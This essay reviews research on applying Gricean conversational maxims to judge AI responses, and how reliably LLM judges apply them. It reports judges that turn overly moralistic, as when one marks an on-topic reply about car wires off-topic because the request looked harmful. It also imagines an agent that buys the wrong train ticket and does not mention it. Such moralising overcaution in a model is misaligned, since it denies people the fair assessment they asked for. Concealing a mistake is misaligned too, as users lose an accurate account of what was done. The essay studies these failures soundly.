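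Transparency can also irritate people. Miehling and colleagues discuss answers that open with "As an AI language model", and cite a 2023 experiment by the company Arthur which found that such hedging frustrates users who want a straight answer. They see a tension between sounding natural and making clear that the user is talking to a machine. But the three transparency submaxims require a model to disclose particular limits, not to announce that it is a machine. The approved summit reply discloses its limits in one sentence without the stock phrase. Repeating a general disclaimer in every answer gives the user no new information and arguably breaks quantity_2.

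OpenAI dealt with a different kind of conflict in the first version of its *Model Spec* (2024), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. Its "chain of command" puts OpenAI's own rules before a developer's instructions, and a developer's instructions before a user's. This ranks the parties who give instructions rather than the qualities of a response, so it would not by itself settle whether courtesy outweighs openness. The IBM scheme ranks neither parties nor qualities and, unlike the Model Spec, applies to users as well as models.

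### New abilities since 2024

Miehling and colleagues expected that better models would change what the maxims require in practice, but not their wording. Memory would give a model information about a user from earlier conversations, and web search would give it information from after its training. They cite OpenAI's announcement of a memory feature for ChatGPT and a press report that the company was developing web search.

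Chatbots now commonly have both features, and some can also do tasks for a user on websites, such as filling in forms. Some models could control robots before the paper appeared. In 2023 Google DeepMind presented RT-2, which was trained partly on text and images from the web and turns written instructions and images from a robot's camera into movements.

These abilities reverse some of the verdicts in the climate example. If an assistant with web search said today that it had no information since its last update, it would be understating what it can do. It should look up the summit or say why it cannot. The claim to be gathering the latest updates was false for the assistant of 2024 but could now be true, though an ordinary chatbot still could not attend the briefing in person. The prediction was right to the extent that Transparency_2 covers both changes without rewording, because it refers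 to whatever the speaker can and cannot do.

The wording of the transparency submaxims fits less well where the danger is no longer that a model exaggerates its abilities. Transparency_1 requires a speaker to disclose the limits of its knowledge, but a user of a system with memory may worry more about how much it knows. Transparency_2 covers the actions a model can perform, not those it has already performed. An agent could describe its abilities accurately, then buy the wrong train ticket and not mention it. If the user asked and the agent denied the mistake, it would violate quality. If the user did not ask, an assessor could appeal to quantity_1, since the user needs to know about the purchase, but none of the three transparency submaxims clearly requires the agent to report it.

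## Whether language models can apply the maxims

The maxims can guide an LLM judge only if the judge can tell when a response breaks them. *Language Models in Dialogue* tests this ability, which the researchers call interpretation. They did not test whether a model's own answers comply with the maxims, arguing that good conduct varies so much with context that the results would be noisy and inconclusive. They also argued that a model must be able to interpret a maxim accurately before it can satisfy that maxim on demand.

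That last claim is doubtful. People can speak grammatically without being able to state the rules, and a model might similarly give relevant answers while being poor at labelling relevance. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how well models judge conversation than of how well they converse.

### The 2024 experiment

The conversations came from hh-rlhf, a public dataset of exchanges between people and AI assistants released by the AI company Anthropic. Miehling and colleagues cut each conversation at successive turns, so an exchange of two questions and two answers became three excerpts: the first question and answer, those plus the second question, and the whole exchange. They sampled 1,000 excerpts, balanced between those ending with the user and those ending with the assistant. The models judged the final turn of each excerpt. Two of the researchers labelled 50 randomly chosen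 excerpts by hand, and these labels served as the correct answers.

The researchers tested three models: Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B from Meta, and Mixtral-8x7B from Mistral. They lacked the access needed to test closed models. The experiment covered 12 submaxims, leaving out quality_2, the honesty requirement, because it is hard to evaluate.

Each prompt covered only one submaxim. It stated the requirement, described what would pass and what would fail, and gave two examples of each. The model returned a verdict and an explanation. Every model judged each excerpt five times per submaxim, with newly drawn examples each time, and the majority verdict counted. That comes to 60,000 verdicts per model.

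To find out which submaxims a model prioritized, the researchers grouped the excerpts by the violations it had marked. The benevolence_2 group, for instance, contained every excerpt that the model had marked as engaging with a harmful request. The paper calls these 12 groups splits, and one excerpt could belong to several. Within each split, the researchers measured how often the model had also marked other violations and how often its labels matched the human ones. If a model often wrongly marks harmful replies as off-topic too, the harm is probably affecting how it labels relevance to the topic.

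Llama-3-70B was most accurate on the two benevolence submaxims and least accurate on manner_2, which concerns language suited to the recipient. Yet its accuracy across all submaxims was lowest in the benevolence_2 split. Both can be true because a model can correctly recognize a harmful reply and then wrongly label it as violating the other submaxims. Overall accuracy also dropped in the relevance_2 and benevolence_1 splits, but by less. When Llama-3-70B marked a reply as off-topic, it tended to mark violations of relevance_1, quality_1 and both quantity submaxims too.

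The smaller Llama model showed the same loss of accuracy around benevolence_2, and Mixtral showed it around benevolence and relevance_2. The researchers concluded that each model ranks the principles internally, and that the high-ranking ones distort its judgments about the rest. They call this conflation, meaning that the model marks a response as violating one submaxim for reasons that belong to another.

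### An on-topic reply marked off-topic

The paper illustrates conflation with a conversation about car wires. A user asks which wires to cut to "mess with the engine", and the assistant tells them, which breaks benevolence_2. The researchers asked Llama-3-70B about relevance_2, which requires only that a reply stay on the subject. The reply does, but the model marked a violation. In its explanation, the model first called the reply an unnatural change of topic, but then wrote that the user's aim may be harmful or illegal and that the assistant should have expressed concern or suggested something else.

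The alternative that the model recommended would have moved further from the user's topic than the reply it rejected. The case would be less clear under relevance_1, which requires a reply to be helpful, because someone could argue that helping to damage a car is not really help. That argument does not apply to relevance_2, which the question was about.

Developers had tuned these models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and Miehling and colleagues think the emphasis on harmlessness made the models "overly moralistic on all dimensions". The experiment does not test this explanation. Comparing the same model before and after such tuning would have tested it.

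### How far the charts support the conclusion

Violations that appear together in a model's labels may also occur together in the conversations. A reply that wanders off the subject usually fails to answer the question and contains unnecessary details, so a perfect judge would also mark violations of relevance_2 alongside those of relevance_1 and quantity. To tell whether a model confuses the maxims or the violations really overlap, the researchers would have needed to compare each model's pattern with the pattern in the human labels. They compared accuracy instead, which is more informative than the model's pattern alone but is based on very few cases.

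Only 50 excerpts had human labels, and each split contains only those that the model marked as violating a particular submaxim. If a model marked a tenth of them, the split would have five excerpts, and changing one label would move the accuracy for that submaxim by 20 percentage points. The researchers present the results as shaded charts and do not tabulate the accuracies or report the number of labelled excerpts in each split, so readers cannot tell which differences are large enough to trust.

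High accuracy on benevolence is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the human labellers found a violation. If harmful replies were rare among the 50, a judge that never marked one would still score well. Harmful conversations may be harder for both people and models to label. The two labellers were authors of the paper, which does not report how often they agreed.

The models' explanations are more direct evidence of conflation, since the one about car wires gives a moral reason for a verdict about topic. But the prompt asked for the verdict before the explanation, so the model may have produced a plausible justification for a verdict that had some other cause. Even so, an explanation that appeals to the wrong criterion is a fault in a judge.

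### Newer judges

All three models are more than two years old, but later research has found similar problems in newer ones. A 2025 review, *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, says LLM judges often conflate separate qualities such as fluency and relevance.

*Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025), the closest later test, examined 25 models that process both images and text. Nine doctoral students compared pairs of responses on one criterion at a time, such as completeness, clarity or freedom from invented details. The researchers discarded comparisons on which the students clearly disagreed. The models then made the same comparisons, also with one criterion per prompt.

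On open-ended tasks, such as describing a photograph, OpenAI's o4-mini did best, matching the students on every criterion in 32.78% of cases. GPT-5 did so in 29.77%. These scores are low partly because they require a match on every criterion. Both models had an average accuracy close to 70%. Each case had about three criteria, and a model that was right 70% of the time on each, with unrelated errors, would get them all right in only about a third of cases.

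Another of the study's measures is better evidence of conflation. In 206 of the open-ended cases, the students preferred one response on some criteria and the other on the rest. GPT-5 picked the same response on every criterion in 37% of these cases, as if it had judged them all from one overall impression. On reasoning tasks, such as mathematics problems with diagrams, the figure was 21%. Xiong and colleagues had removed pairs on which three strong models agreed about overall quality, so ordinary comparisons should be easier. None of their criteria concerned harm, so the study supports the general claim about conflation but not the claim that models put morality first.

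*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a blunter test, on conversations about health. The researchers reversed the meaning of a criterion but left the conversation and the response unchanged, so a judge that followed the criterion should have reversed its verdict every time. The judge reversed its verdict for 16.8% of one model's responses and 32.2% of another's. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria. The researchers checked them by hand, but poor wording may still explain some of the failures.

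Presenting several criteria together adds to the problem. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares models' verdicts when they are given one criterion at a time with their verdicts when they are given the whole list. For Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, the two methods agreed on 88.7% of individual criteria in a set of medical conversations. They agreed on every criterion in only 36% of conversations, because a single different verdict counts as a mismatch for the whole list. Random variation cannot explain the differences, since the models gave nearly identical verdicts when the same prompt was repeated.

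The same researchers trained models to judge a list of criteria as they would judge each criterion separately. This worked well on scientific questions, where Qwen3-32B's rate of full agreement rose from 25% to 42%, but on the medical conversations its rate stayed at 36%. The method partly meets Miehling and colleagues' call for training that teaches models to distinguish the submaxims. However, it treats a model's separate verdicts as correct, and the mistaken verdict about the car wires was one of these. If a model confuses harm with irrelevance when it sees one criterion, the method would teach it to make the same mistake with a list.

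People also let their judgment of one quality influence their judgment of another, which psychologists call the halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured this effect in 12 models that graded school essays, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When models and trained human graders scored the same essays on the same scales, no model showed more halo than the more susceptible of the two humans. Sunkavalli considers the comparison unresolved because an earlier one between different sets of essays had found the opposite. Asking about each quality in a separate prompt roughly halved the halo in a test of six cheaper models. The 2024 experiment already used separate prompts, so the conflation it found occurred despite that precaution.

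The high accuracy on benevolence may not extend to every kind of harm. According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), judges agree fairly well on visible features, such as whether a response refuses a request involving violence, but models do not share a definition of safety. Benevolence_2 often depends on whether the assistant refused, which is easy to see, while Benevolence_1 also covers insensitivity, which is less obvious.

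### Using the maxims to choose the better response

A judge that applies the maxims imperfectly might still be useful. In *AMULET*, Ramnath, Mudgil and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o long conversations, each with two candidate final replies, one of which the dataset recorded as preferred. The model picked the reply that better satisfied each of the 12 submaxims from the 2024 experiment, then picked an overall winner. Because LLM judges tend to favour the reply presented first, the researchers ran every comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time. They counted an answer as correct only if the model picked the preferred reply both times.

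On HH-TEST, which comes from the same Anthropic data as the 2024 experiment, GPT-4o scored 49.8% using the maxims alone and 55.9% when the researchers simply asked it which reply was better and why. The maxims also did worse than the simple question on the other three datasets. The result depends partly on the model, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 59.8% on HH-TEST with the maxims and 59.1% with the simple question.

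The maxims worked better as a supplement to another method. The researchers also had GPT-4o identify dialogue acts, meaning the function of each turn, such as asking, thanking or correcting. This method alone scored 59.8% on HH-TEST. When its two runs disagreed, the researchers counted a tie and used the maxims to break it, which raised the score to 62.6%.

This improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the scoring treats a tie as a failure. Any method of settling ties will turn some of them into correct answers. The test of a good tie-breaker is whether it is right more often than wrong, and the changes in Ramnath and colleagues' totals show this (in percentage points, with small differences due to rounding):

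| Dataset | Fall in ties | Rise in correct choices | Rise in wrong choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-TEST | 6.8 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| HH-TRAIN | 5.6 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| WildFeedback | 5.9 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Nectar | 3.2 | 2.2 | 0.9 |

On HH-TEST, using the maxims to break ties produced more wrong choices than correct ones. Breaking the same ties at random would have added about 3.4 points of correct choices, more than the maxims did. On the other datasets, the maxims did better than random choice, clearly on WildFeedback and Nectar and narrowly on HH-TRAIN. HH-TEST had too few very long conversations for the researchers to analyse them separately, so its result may be partly chance. Some ties may also have had no right answer, since Ramnath and colleagues found many pairs in which both replies were equally plausible.

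Preferred replies most often did better on the submaxims of quantity, quality, relevance and manner, and on transparency_1, which requires a speaker to disclose the limits of its knowledge. Benevolence_2 made a difference only in Nectar, and transparency_3 made almost no difference outside it. The benevolence result is unsurprising for the Anthropic data, because the researchers used only the "helpful" subset, which offers few occasions to apply benevolence.

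For the same reason, AMULET provides little evidence about whether GPT-4o confuses harm with other faults. The researchers checked some of GPT-4o's verdicts on individual submaxims by hand and judged 96% of them correct, a much better result than the 2024 experiment would suggest. But the conversations contained few harmful requests, so the judge had few chances to make the mistake seen in the car wires example.

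### Where people disagree with the judge

Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026), in *Not What, But How*, used Grice's four maxims without the two new ones. Their system, FRANZ, examines how language models phrase answers to questions from Reddit. They used a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to judge the answers against each maxim in a separate prompt. Two people then checked whether each of its verdicts on 150 answers was correct.

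| Maxim | First checker agreed | Second checker agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 94% | 92% |
| Quantity | 71% | 82% |
| Relation | 51% | 73% |
| Manner | 71% | 84% |

In FRANZ, quality concerns whether an answer seems reliable, for example by including an explanation and avoiding exaggeration, not whether it is factually correct. The figures for quality therefore do not show that the model could recognize false statements. The checkers also saw the model's verdict before giving their own, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

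Results were worst for relation, Grice's name for relevance, perhaps partly because the checkers' instructions made the maxims overlap. They said that a relevant answer addresses all aspects of the question and that an answer with enough information omits nothing critical, so an answer that ignores half the question fails both tests. Manner also overlapped with quantity, since it included conciseness and quantity already ruled out unnecessary details. The two checkers agreed with each other least often on relation, so the model cannot be the only source of the problem. Pawar and colleagues advise readers to treat the results for the maxims, especially relation, as rougher than their other findings.

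Clearer wording could reduce this kind of overlap. Daly and Miehling later helped create EvalAssist, a tool for refining the criteria that an LLM judge applies. Better wording would probably help less in the car wires case, where the requirement to stay on topic was already clear but the model marked the reply down for being harmful.
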